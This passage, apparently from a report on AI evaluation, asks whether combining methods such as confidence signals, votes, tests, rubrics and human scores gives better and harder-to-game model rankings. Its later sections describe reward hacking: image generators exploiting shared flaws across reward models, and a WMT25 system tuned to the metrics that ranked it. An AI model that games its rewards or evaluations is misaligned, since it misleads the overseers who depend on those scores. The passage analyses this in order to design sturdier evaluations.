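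Ding also combined three signs of confidence: agreement between a model's own answers, the confidence it states, and the probability it assigns to its answer being true. On 50 science questions, agreement was the best single sign, with a correlation of 0.31 with being right. The three signs averaged 0.24, and the combination reached 0.30. The combination estimated the actual chance of being right much better, with an average error of 13 percentage points compared with 30 for agreement alone. It would therefore help a lot if an evaluator needs a realistic error rate, but not if they only want to know which answers to check first.

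### Results in use

None of these studies tested whether a combined ranking predicts how well models do at real work. They used human labels, votes or known answers as proxies. METR came closest when it had maintainers review patches that had passed tests, but it compared the two methods and did not combine them into one score.

A company could test directly whether a published composite score predicts the order of models better than one of its parts does. It would assign customer questions to several models at random and record how many each one resolves without a second contact. With success rates near 70%, it would need about 4,200 cases per model for a difference of two percentage points to equal two standard errors. Many companies handle that many cases in a week. Different companies would probably find that different parts predict best, which is a reason to doubt that there is a general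 answer.

### Is a combined score harder to game?

Combining methods can make a ranking harder to game, because a trick that works on one method rarely works on the others. A confident tone may win votes, but it won't make a program pass its tests, and a reviewer may dislike code written only to pass them. If three scores have equal weight, a developer who inflates one of them by 12 points raises the average by only 4.

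On a close leaderboard, 4 points can still be enough for first place. A developer can also train on several scores at once. Arena reported in October 2026 that it had trained image generators on both explicit rubrics and human preferences learned from 5 million votes. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard. Another, Ideogram 4, passed every open-source model listed there.

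This shows that models can practically be trained against two methods together, though not that they gamed either one. New visitors voted on the results, so people evidently did prefer the images. But the votes measure much the same thing as one of the two training signals, so they can't reveal a loss in a quality that neither the votes nor the rubrics cover, such as variety. In the HUSE experiments on headlines, variety fell while human ratings rose.

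Training a model on one method's scores can also improve its results on another. In November, Arena reported that training with a reward based only on how an AI agent fared when using an application had raised a model's score by 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning 57% of votes against its earlier version. The agent's verdicts evidently reflected something that people value, so a developer who trains on a score isn't necessarily gaming it.

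Whether the combination gives any protection depends on its parts. *Strong Reward Only*, another study of image generators, finds that training on several reward models does not by itself prevent reward hacking, and that the outcome depends heavily on how reliable each reward model is. If they all overrate saturated colours, for example, a generator can score well on all of them by using such colours. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe different weaknesses in the two usual kinds of image reward. Models trained on human preferences don't reveal their criteria, while judges that follow hand-written rubrics may not reflect what people prefer. This difference is useful because a flaw in one kind of reward is less likely to occur in the other. The difference would shrink if developers based their rubrics on which images win votes.

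The clearest case of a composite that failed is AutoRank in the 2025 translation contest. It overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained on close relatives of two of AutoRank's metrics. Before the human results came in, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that an automatic ranking might favour systems that use a quality metric to pick among candidate translations.

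The organisers discovered the problem because they had kept the human scores separate. If they had averaged them with AutoRank, a system with 90 from the metrics and 60 from people would have had the same average as one with 75 from both, and the average wouldn't have shown that the first had been tuned to the metrics. Human scores were also the one component that developers couldn't compute while training. A private test set has the same advantage until its questions leak, but the advantage shrinks each time a developer submits another variant and sees the score.
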